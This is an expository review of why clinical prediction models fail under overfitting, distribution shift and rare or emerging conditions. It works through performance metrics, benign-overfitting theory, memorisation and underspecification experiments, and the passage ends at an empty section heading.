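# Overfitting, distribution shift and failure on rare or emerging conditions in clinical prediction

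## What overfitting, distribution shift and rarity mean in clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease or that an event such as death or relapse will follow. Models range from regression equations with a dozen terms to large neural networks that take in whole images or medical records. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone and more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19, and says that very few models reach routine use.

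A model may predict well for patients at the hospital where it was built and badly for patients elsewhere. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024), Lasko, Strobl and Stead trace this problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on outside data. Many of the failures that people call "overfitting" fall outside the word's narrow technical meaning and need a different remedy.

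### Training and the held-out test

Developers begin with the records of n past patients. Each record holds a set of inputs x and a known outcome y. The developers choose a loss function L, which measures how far a prediction f(x) lies from the true outcome (the squared difference, for instance), and a computer then searches a family of candidate functions for the one with the lowest average loss on the records:

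R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

A clinic cares about a model's expected loss on future patients. Computing this would require data on every possible patient, so researchers use the average loss on past patients instead. This assumes that future patients come from the same population as past ones, an assumption that Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) call crucial in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. The training distribution consists of the population and the recording practices that produced the training data.

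The average loss on the training records makes the model look better than it is, because training selected the function to fit those records. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they set some patients aside, usually at random, and measure performance on them after training. Authors often describe the two portions of data as independent, but Collins and colleagues object to that label. No patient appears in both portions, but both come from the same source. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, both portions contain that pattern. So a held-out test estimates the expected loss on the training distribution and gives no information about any other distribution.

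The gap can be large even when nothing about the disease has changed. Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients. If 90% of patients in a held-out test are under 65, the overall error is 6.5%. At a hospital where only 40% are under 65, it is 14%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives this general reason why a model with a low average error in testing can perform badly in deployment. It adds that in fields like medicine, outcomes are recorded only for patients whom someone decided to test or follow up, so the held-out test data may misrepresent even the hospital they came from.

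Splitting the data carelessly can invalidate the test. The developers of CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, first split their data by image instead of by patient, so images of the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. This is a form of data leakage, which occurs when the training data contain test cases or information about them. The developers corrected the split, but the model still failed to generalize to other hospitals, as Lasko and colleagues point out.

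Two further kinds of test use data from outside the training distribution. External validation uses patients from an institution that supplied no training data, and temporal validation uses patients from a later period. (Some statisticians count temporal validation as external, others as internal.) *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) reviews 119 prediction models published in 2020, of which 100 had no external validation. Collins and colleagues think a new model can go without immediate external validation if its development data are large and represent the patients on whom clinicians will use it. Passing external validation is not conclusive either. Dockès and colleagues warn that separately collected datasets can share a bias, for example when severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere.

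### Measures of performance

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines its results on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a decision threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women as high risk, and 414 of these had cancer. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had cancer.

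Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 79%.

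AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since 23% more cancers occurred than its probabilities added up to. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking, and hence the AUROC, unchanged, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

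For models that must name one disease out of hundreds or thousands, researchers usually report recall@1, the share of cases in which the model ranks the correct diagnosis first.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one group, the sick or the well, and do not depend on how many patients belong to each. PPV does:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

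Among 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 900 of the 1,000 who are ill and 450 of the 9,000 who are well. Its PPV is 900 out of 1,350, or about 67%. At a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, ten of 20,000 patients are ill, and the model flags nine of them along with about 1,000 who are well. PPV falls to about 0.9%, although the model and its AUROC are unchanged. Whether some 111 false alarms per true case are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. They might be if it leads to a cheap blood test. For ADNEX, where the consequence is extensive surgery, the 10% threshold corresponds to accepting at most nine false alarms per true case.

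Several researchers have advised against using AUROC for rare conditions on these grounds. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that AUROC is misleading, because it measures ranking correctly at any prevalence. They also hold that no AUROC value by itself makes a model useful, a point that reports of a high AUROC for a rare disease tend to omit.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to. X usually stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is how often each kind of patient appears, P(Y) is how common the condition is, and P(Y|X) is how probable the condition is for a patient with given inputs.

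Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used in an older population. Dockès and colleagues studied this kind of shift in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000 others. Models trained on a younger sample did worse on older participants than models trained on an older sample. A flexible model beat a simple linear one with or without the shift. The linear model could fit only part of the range of patients well, so following the common advice to guard against shift by choosing a simpler model would have made predictions worse here. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) proposes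 dropping the textbook condition that P(Y|X) stays fixed, because an unmeasured factor can change the mix of patients and their risks together.

Prevalence shift, also known as label shift, is a change in how common a disease is, P(Y), while the way it presents, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, two hospitals may see a disease at different rates although its symptoms are identical in both. The probability that a patient with given symptoms is ill also changes, and Bayes' rule predicts by how much. Suppose a well-calibrated model from a clinic with 10% prevalence gives a patient a risk of 50%. The evidence has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. Where the prevalence is 1 in 2,000, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:1,999 to 9:1,999, a risk of about 0.45%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can make this correction without retraining the model.

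Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), beyond what a change in prevalence explains. Collins and colleagues mention surgical techniques that have improved over the years. A patient with the same age, blood pressure and diagnosis is now more likely to survive the operation than similar patients in the training data were, so the model overstates the risk. Changes in measurement can have the same effect. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that moves to a hospital with different monitoring equipment, where the same patient produces different readings. The equipment needs calibrating because a given reading now means something else. Analysts who see that the inputs differ may reweight the training data, the standard remedy for covariate shift, but this achieves little.

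Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several of these components change together more often than not. For instance, hospital patients are usually sicker than those who visit a family doctor, so moving a model from one setting to the other changes both the prevalence and the typical appearance of the disease. Sensitivity and specificity then change too, although a shift in prevalence alone would not affect them. They can even rise, since a model may do better at a new site that happens to see more of an easily recognised subtype, as Lasko and colleagues note.

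### Three failures that share a name

Overfitting in the strict sense, as Lasko and colleagues define it, means learning patterns that are present only by chance in the training set and will therefore be missing from new data, even if the new patients come from the same population. Collins and colleagues demonstrate it with data on 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They predicted death from four real clinical measurements and ten columns of pure noise, using all the data and then 500 random subsets at each of several sample sizes between 200 and 10,000. With all the data, the model's AUROC was 0.815. In small subsets, AUROC on the training data ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, while AUROC on a held-out 30% of the subset was much lower and varied widely. In very large samples, the difference between training and test performance almost disappeared. Held-out tests can therefore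 detect this kind of overfitting, and more data can correct it, although theorists have found that some very large models fit the noise in their training data and still predict well on a held-out test ("benign overfitting").

A model can also rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training distribution but nowhere else. These patterns are real within that distribution, not sampling noise. Lasko and colleagues write that, given enough data, a powerful model can learn the clinical significance of an X-ray coming from a particular machine or a certain physician ordering a test. Because shortcuts also hold in the test portion of the data, they raise the held-out score. Models with similar scores may therefore behave quite differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification. Adding records from the same hospital only reinforces the pattern. Lasko and colleagues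 reasonably decline to call this cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why. The information is useful where the pattern holds, but relying on it becomes a fault when the model is used elsewhere.

Rarity is a separate cause of failure, because a model can miss a rare disease without having fitted noise or used a shortcut. A training set of one million patients contains about 500 people with a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, and perhaps one person with a disease that affects one in a million. Those 500 people account for 0.05% of the terms in the average loss, so a model that ignores them may still come close to the minimum loss.

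Overfitting and rarity overlap more than their definitions suggest. A model trained on a vast dataset may overfit, in the strict sense, to the few patients who have the rare disease, because five hundred cases is a small sample for a model with millions of adjustable parameters. The risk of overfitting depends on the number of cases relative to the model's complexity, and the total size of a dataset can hide how few cases it contains.

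### Few examples and none

The European Union defines a rare disease as one that affects no more than 1 person in 2,000. The United States sets the limit at fewer than 200,000 people nationwide, which was about 1 in 1,160 when Congress adopted it in 1983. Orphanet, the European reference database, defines an ultra-rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in a million. Health authorities that decide on drug funding use a much higher limit for ultra-rare diseases, typically 1 in 50,000, according to *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions* (2025).

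Most rare diseases are ultra-rare, but most patients with a rare disease have one of the more common ones. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,585 diseases in Orphanet and put the prevalence of 84.5% of them below one in a million, while 149 of the most common accounted for about four-fifths of all patients. The 84.5% depends partly on an assumption, because 2,840 of the diseases appear in the literature only as reports of single cases or families, and the study placed all of these in the lowest prevalence class. A model may look far worse when tested on one case per disease, where most cases are ultra-rare, than when tested on patients as they arrive, most of whom have the more common rare diseases.

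An ordinary held-out test can reveal little about how well a model detects a rare disease. Among 10,000 patients, about five have a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 2,000. If the model misses all five, its accuracy drops by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice. Detecting all five is nearly as uninformative. The measured sensitivity is then 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends down to about 48%, because a model with a true sensitivity of 48% would still detect all five about one time in 40. For an ultra-rare disease, 99 out of 100 test sets of this size would contain no cases.

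When the training data include only a few patients of a certain kind, developers can give each one more weight, in proportion to how much more often such patients occur in the target population than in the training data. This can make the model unstable, because a handful of people then have a large influence on it. If the training data include no such patients, there is nothing to weight. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no weighting can turn into a dataset of men and women. Ulichney and Coston's method for estimating, before deployment, how a model will perform at a new site has the same limit, because its proof requires that every kind of patient at the new site could also have appeared in the original data.

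A model that chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses has zero sensitivity for any disease not on the list. Language models, which write their answers as free text, can in principle name a disease that was absent from their specialised training data, but they are much less accurate on such diseases. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* that one such system, MINT, reached a recall@1 of 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on diseases outside it. The lack of training examples may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of diseases may also differ in difficulty, and the underlying language model may have processed texts about diseases in either group.

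An emerging condition is a disease, variant or form of illness that did not exist, or that nobody had recorded, when developers trained the model. A long-known ultra-rare disease can also be missing from a training set, but developers can look for cases in other hospitals or in the published literature. For an emerging condition, no such cases exist yet, and the first ones may carry the wrong label. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, until April 2020. Before then, Butler and colleagues note, clinicians recorded it as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

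## What theory says about large models when the data change

Statisticians have traditionally expected a model's error on new data to follow a U shape as its capacity grows, falling and then rising, because a model that is too rigid misses real patterns and one that is too flexible overfits. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

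Large neural networks are often exceptions to this rule. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that they typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, even where their accuracy on test data is only 50–80%. The same training methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, after researchers replace every label with a random one. Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks can only have memorised them. Yet networks of this kind predict well on new photographs when they are trained on the true labels. A model that can fit noise therefore does not necessarily fail, at least when the new data come from the training distribution.

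### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. Each model was a two-layer network whose first layer computed features using random, fixed weights, so training set only the coefficients in the second. As the number of features grew, the error on new digits fell and then rose, following the classical U. It peaked at 10,000 features, one per image, where the model could only just fit all the images and had no predictive ability. With still more features, the error fell again, to well below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues also found this pattern, called double descent, in two-layer networks with both layers trained and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

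A model with barely enough features has essentially one way to fit every training case, which usually requires very large coefficients. A larger model can fit the same cases in many ways, and the training procedure finds the one with the smallest coefficients. In a demonstration with ten data points, the coefficients of a curve built from 40 random features had a total size (a rescaled norm) of about 695. A curve built from 4,000 features also passed through all ten points but was simpler, in that its norm was about 159 and it looked smoother.

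A network with many parameters may still not be past the peak, which comes roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of training cases times the number of classes. Belkin and colleagues calculate that a network would need about a billion parameters to pass the peak on ImageNet, more than many networks for that dataset had in 2018. They consider the classical U-shaped curve the better guide for those smaller networks. A hospital model of a given size could lie on either side of the peak, depending on how many patients its developers trained it on.

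### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out exactly when a perfect fit to noisy data does no harm in the simplest case. Suppose that a patient's outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus random noise:

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₚxₚ + ε

The developers have n patients, fewer than the number of features. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then reproduce all n outcomes exactly, including the noise. The minimum-norm rule chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. If X is the table of training data, with one row per patient, the solution is

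θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is also where gradient descent, the usual training method, ends up in linear regression if it starts with all coefficients at zero.

A model with many weak features can fit noise in its training data exactly and still predict almost the same outcomes for new patients as it would without the noise. Suppose that one patient's recorded outcome is 1 unit too high by chance, and that the model has 10,000 weak features, each equal to +a or −a at random in every patient. To fit this error, the rule gives each feature a coefficient of size 1/(10,000a), with a sign that matches this patient's value. For this patient, the 10,000 contributions add up to exactly 1. For a new patient, the signs are unrelated, so the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. With 100 weak features, the sum would typically be about 0.1.

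In the general case, the features combine into uncorrelated directions, which one can sort by their variance in the training population, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … . The model's excess error, meaning its squared error beyond that of the best possible linear model, is

Σ λᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²

An error in a coefficient thus matters in proportion to how much its direction varies among patients. Suppose that k directions are strong and the rest are weak, and let R be the effective number of weak directions:

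R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²  (sums over the weak directions)

If all weak directions have the same variance, R is their number. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, fitting the noise adds σ²(k/n + n/R) to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from n patients. The term n/R is the error from using the weak directions to fit the noise of n patients. Overfitting is benign when both terms are small and the total variance, divided by the variance of the strongest direction, is small compared with n. If that ratio is too large, the rule shrinks the useful coefficients too far.

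With 1,000 patients, ten strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, the ratio of strong directions to patients (k/n) and the ratio of patients to weak directions (n/R) are both 0.01. Fitting the noise then adds prediction error equal to about 2% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 weak directions, n/R would be 0.5 and overfitting would increase the error substantially. Benign overfitting therefore requires far more weak directions than patients.

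After training, the noise remains in coefficients that rarely matter because their directions hardly vary in the training population. As *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes, one training case can strongly influence such a direction, so replacing that case may change the fitted model noticeably while its average error stays low. Two models can therefore have the same held-out score but different coefficients, which is a simple instance of underspecification.

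### When the inputs change

Suppose a model's coefficient for some feature is wrong by 0.3, and the feature has a variance of 0.01 in the training population. The mistake adds 0.3² × 0.01 = 0.0009 to the squared error, too little to detect in a held-out test. If the variance at another hospital is 1, the same mistake adds 0.3² × 1 = 0.09, a hundred times as much. The model is unchanged, and the increase comes purely from covariate shift.

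Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, prove that under the minimum-norm rule, each direction's contribution to the error from noise is multiplied by the ratio of its new variance to its old one. A model can therefore do better at a new site than on its training distribution if a direction full of fitted noise varies less there. When they tested linear models on altered photographs, blurring the images, which removes fine detail, reduced the error, and adding visual noise increased it.

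Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, ask which covariate shifts leave benign overfitting intact. They study ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and includes the minimum-norm rule as a special case. They assume that the true coefficients are the same in both populations. In their analysis, overfitting stays benign, with an error that shrinks as fast as it would without a shift, under these conditions:

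- In the training population, a few strong directions dominate, and the effective number of weak directions is much larger than the number of patients.
- The true signal lies almost entirely in the strong directions.
- In the new population, variance in the strong directions is at most a constant multiple of what it was.
- The overall variance in the weak directions is similar to what it was in training, or smaller.

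The weak directions need not match one by one. Variance may move from some of them to others, or concentrate in a few, as long as its overall size does not grow much. The error from noise has the bound

constant × σ² × [(k/n) × a + (n/R) × b]

where a is the average factor by which variance has grown in the strong directions, and b is a weighted average of the same factor in the weak ones. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, the bracket equals 0.02 without a shift. If the variance of every weak direction rises a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, it becomes 0.01 + 1, or 1.01. Overfitting that cost 2% of the noise variance now costs about as much as the noise itself.

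Extra capacity also helps in one way under shift. Part of a model's error comes from shrinking the true coefficients rather than from noise. Tang and colleagues show that this part tolerates more growth in the weak directions when there are more of them, so their work does not imply that larger linear models are always more fragile.

But when the weak directions do become important, a simpler method can have lower error. Tang and colleagues construct a case in which every direction has a variance of 1 in the new population, including those that were weak in training. The error of ridge regression falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training patients, whatever penalty the developers choose. Principal component regression finds the k strongest directions in the training data and fits coefficients only for those, and its error falls as 1/n. Halving the error therefore takes at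 least four times as many patients with ridge regression, but twice as many with principal component regression.

That advantage depends on the signal lying in the strong directions, which is less likely for rare diseases. A clinical sign that 1 in 2,000 patients has, recorded as 0 or 1, has a variance of about 0.0005. It is therefore a weak direction, even if its presence almost confirms the diagnosis. Principal component regression is likely to discard it. A flexible model keeps it but estimates its coefficient poorly. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the sign, its variance is 0.25, or 500 times as large, and either approach leads to much larger prediction errors.

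Covariate shift is the favourable case, because the true coefficients stay fixed. In the analysis by Mallinar and colleagues, a change in the coefficients adds a separate error term that does not depend on the amount of training data. If the effect of a feature with variance 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.2 because treatment has improved, a model with the old coefficient has an extra squared error of 0.09, however many patients it was trained on. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) considers data with one dominant direction. If the outcome's dependence on that direction changes, and the variance along that direction is large enough, overfitting becomes "catastrophic", meaning that the error grows without limit.

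A few patients from the new hospital can help with both kinds of shift. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, fit a model to the old data, then find the coefficients closest to that model's that fit the new data perfectly. They derive exact formulas for the expected error when all directions have equal variance. Suppose there are 1,000 features, 500 patients from the old hospital and 100 from the new one. The squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and the squared difference between the hospitals' coefficients is 0.2. With a noise variance of 0.1, the formulas give an excess error of about 0.91 for a model fitted to the new patients alone and 0.64 for the combined method. With a noise variance of 0.5, the figures are about 0.96 and 1.05, so using the old records increases the error even though the two hospitals are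 fairly similar, because the records add more noise than information.

### The domain-adaptation bound

These results concern linear models. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general guarantee, which holds for any family of models that make yes-or-no predictions:

error in the new population ≤ error in the training population + d + λ

The term d measures how different the two populations are for a given family of models. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate in each population, and d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models. The term λ is the lowest error, summed over both populations, that any single model in the family can achieve. If patients who look identical have different outcomes at the two hospitals, no model can be right about both, and λ is large.

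The bound is useful for explaining failure but seldom works as a guarantee for a particular hospital, partly because λ depends on outcomes in the new population. Anyone with enough of these outcomes can measure the model's error directly. Developers without them usually assume that λ is small, which amounts to assuming that no serious concept shift has occurred.

The distance causes trouble for high-capacity models in particular. Suppose one network in the family can tell whether a scan came from the new hospital, and is right 99% of the time for scans from each hospital. It disagrees with a trivial model that always answers "no" on 99% of scans from the new hospital and 1% from the original one, so d is at least 0.98. For a model with a 5% error in training, the upper bound on error at the new hospital is then at least 103%, which guarantees nothing. The model's actual error there might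 still be 6%, because its diagnoses may not depend on the features that identify the hospital.

A family of simpler models may be unable to distinguish between the hospitals, which lowers d, but it may also contain no model that diagnoses well at both, which raises λ. The bound does not determine which effect is larger. It also applies to the overall error rate, which errors on rare diseases barely affect.

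### Why memorising single cases can help

In the linear results, fitting noise is at best harmless. Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary for accuracy. His definition compares a model trained on the full dataset with one trained without a particular example. The extent to which an algorithm memorises example i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

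A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it has seen it.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most of them rare, and assumes that a model cannot predict well for some of them until it has been trained on at least one member. Suppose an unusual form of a disease appears once among 100,000 training patients. It may affect about 1 in 100,000 people, in which case memorising the record will help with future patients who have it. The record may also be an error, or a case that will never recur. An algorithm cannot distinguish these possibilities from a single record, so it has to memorise the useless cases as well to capture the useful ones.

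His theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single cases the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency, among future cases, of the subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training data. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation in the training data. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

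Limiting memorisation reduces accuracy mainly on rare groups, because a model can learn about common ones from many examples. Feldman uses this to explain why differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, reduces accuracy more for less frequent subgroups. In results he cites, differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, where the images are fairly uniform, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. By the same reasoning, a hospital that limits memorisation to protect patients' records or prevent overfitting may lose accuracy first on its rarest patients.

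Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image collections. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. For 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, accuracy depended substantially on particular training images, and for 1,298 of them it depended on a single one. Memorisation therefore had a real but modest effect for photographs of everyday objects, and a much smaller one on MNIST.

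Medical records may contain more labelling errors than these collections, which weakens the case for memorising them. In Feldman's analysis, memorising a wrong label is harmful if the dataset contains many similar patients with the right one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, adds that memorisation may reduce accuracy when errors are frequent, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

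Feldman's theorem also concerns new cases from the training distribution. If a rare form of disease becomes more common but looks the same, a memorised case of it should become more useful. If the training data contain no cases of the disease, the model has none to memorise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests an intermediate possibility, in which a model handles an unseen combination of features by combining those it memorised from separate rare examples.

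Memorisation can do harm when the data contain a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows this in a small artificial classification problem. In a clinical version of the problem, the type of X-ray machine might correctly predict pneumonia for 95% of training patients. A model that cannot memorise will eventually have to learn what pneumonia looks like to get the other 5% right. One that can may instead classify most patients by the machine and remember the exceptions from incidental details of their images. Its training error is then zero, so further training does not push it to learn what the disease looks like, and it fails at a hospital with different machines.

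### The argument for less capacity

In the preprint *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues against large models in medicine, finance and policy on the grounds that, where the rules change, extra capacity amplifies noise because a flexible model exploits patterns that will soon disappear. Old data also lose their value as practice changes, so developers cannot just wait until they have enough. Lukas proposes building models whose structure prevents them from representing detail that the data cannot support. For example, a drug-dosing model with about four physiological parameters cannot learn irrelevant patterns in the timing of blood tests.

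Lukas measures complexity by the number of independent quantities needed to describe a model's behaviour, and accepts that a model with a billion parameters can be simple by this standard. The argument is therefore closer to the theory of benign overfitting than it sounds, because a minimum-norm model with ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones behaves much like a model with ten coefficients on its training distribution.

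His main clinical evidence comes from 68,546 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. He trained two models on stays from 2008–2014 to predict death in hospital, and tested them on later years. One was a logistic regression with nine features chosen by experts, and the other was a neural network with all available numeric features. Their AUROCs were:

| Period | Logistic regression | Neural network |
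|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network ranked patients better than the simple model in both later periods, so a hospital choosing between the two in 2017 would have done better with the network. Lukas still judges the comparison in the simple model's favor, because its AUROC did not fall between the first period and the last, while the network's fell by 0.194. That drop is weak evidence about changing rules. The network's first-period AUROC of 0.954 appears to come from the same stays that Lukas used for training, so some of the drop, perhaps most of it, may be ordinary overfitting that a held-out test from 2008–2014 would have exposed. The two models also used different features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

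His test on 1.35 million consumer loans supports his argument better. The large model had the higher AUROC in the training years, 2011–2012, but the reported changes imply that an eight-feature regression had the higher AUROC by 2015–2016 (at least 0.69, compared with 0.68).

Lukas also scored 15 fields for how stable and rich in data they are, and reports that the score predicted the better type of model in 13 of them. But the definition of "better" varies, and in unstable fields the simple model counts as better if its performance drops less, even if the complex model is more accurate after the shift. On accuracy alone, the simple model was better in six of the ten unstable fields, equal in one and worse in three. In an accompanying simulation, robustness falls as capacity grows, but this follows largely from defining capacity as the number of spurious features available to the model.

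Extra capacity therefore does not always hurt under shift. Tang and colleagues prove that overfitting stays benign under some covariate shifts, and in the UK Biobank experiment by Dockès and colleagues, a flexible model beat a linear one with and without a shift. It is much more plausible that extra capacity hurts when it allows a model to rely on relations that later change, and the artificial X-ray example shows how this can happen.

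Feldman and Lukas disagree most sharply about rare patients. Limiting a model to a few expert-chosen features may remove a shortcut, but it may also remove the only sign that identifies a rare disease. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rare cases look the same in later data, and that can't be determined in advance from either argument. Lukas advises training a simple and a complex model, comparing them on shifted data, and adopting the complex one only if it is clearly better there. This is sensible whichever theory is right, as long as results for rare conditions are reported separately.

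### From linear models to deployed ones

Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models with very many features, but the proof requires features built from independent components, and these features are not. The independence assumption matters even for linear models. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, at least for some alternatives to the minimum-norm rule. The distribution of a clinical sign present in only one of 2,000 patients is very far from Gaussian.

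In experiments, Mallinar and colleagues found that beneficial and harmful shifts affect fully connected networks much as they affect linear models, but only when each input has more dimensions than there are training cases. They also cite earlier studies in which overfitting was not benign in many practical settings. Deployed clinical models may differ further from the theory. Their developers may stop training before the fit is perfect, or start from a network already trained on other data, so that it is unknown how training selects one solution among many.

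The theorems also leave out quantities that a hospital would need. Their constants are usually unspecified, so they describe how the error changes with the number of patients or features, but not how large it is. Like the domain-adaptation bound, they concern only the average error.

Hospital staff can check one part of the theory before they use a model. Calculating an input's variance does not require outcome data, so they can look for measurements that vary far more among their own patients than in the training data. They cannot tell from this how wrong the model's coefficients for those measurements are. With a neural network, which computes its own features from an image or a record, they may not know which quantities to compare.

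## Experiments on shortcuts and arbitrary training choices

When a model does badly at a second hospital, the cause is hard to identify because patients, equipment and record-keeping all differ. In an experiment, researchers change one element of the training or test and keep the rest fixed.

### Same data, same score, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that underspecification is a key reason why models fail in use. One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. If the rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β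 = 0.3 with D = 10 fit the early data equally well. The first pair gives a peak with 4.5% of the population infected, and the second gives 30%. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the search for a fit began.

Neural networks also start training with arbitrary coefficients, which are generated at random from a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the seed or a similar detail, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which use altered or specially selected data to probe a particular weakness. They checked how far the models' results diverged, whether held-out scores predicted the differences, and whether the differences were systematic or sampling noise.

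Fifty networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an average held-out accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would be more accurate on the pixelated versions.

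Linear models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants in UK Biobank. Many variants are so closely correlated that any one can represent its group, and the models differed only in which variant they used for each group. All the models scored similarly on British participants, but their scores varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, so a model's score on British participants only weakly predicted its score on the others.

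### Retinas, skin and kidneys

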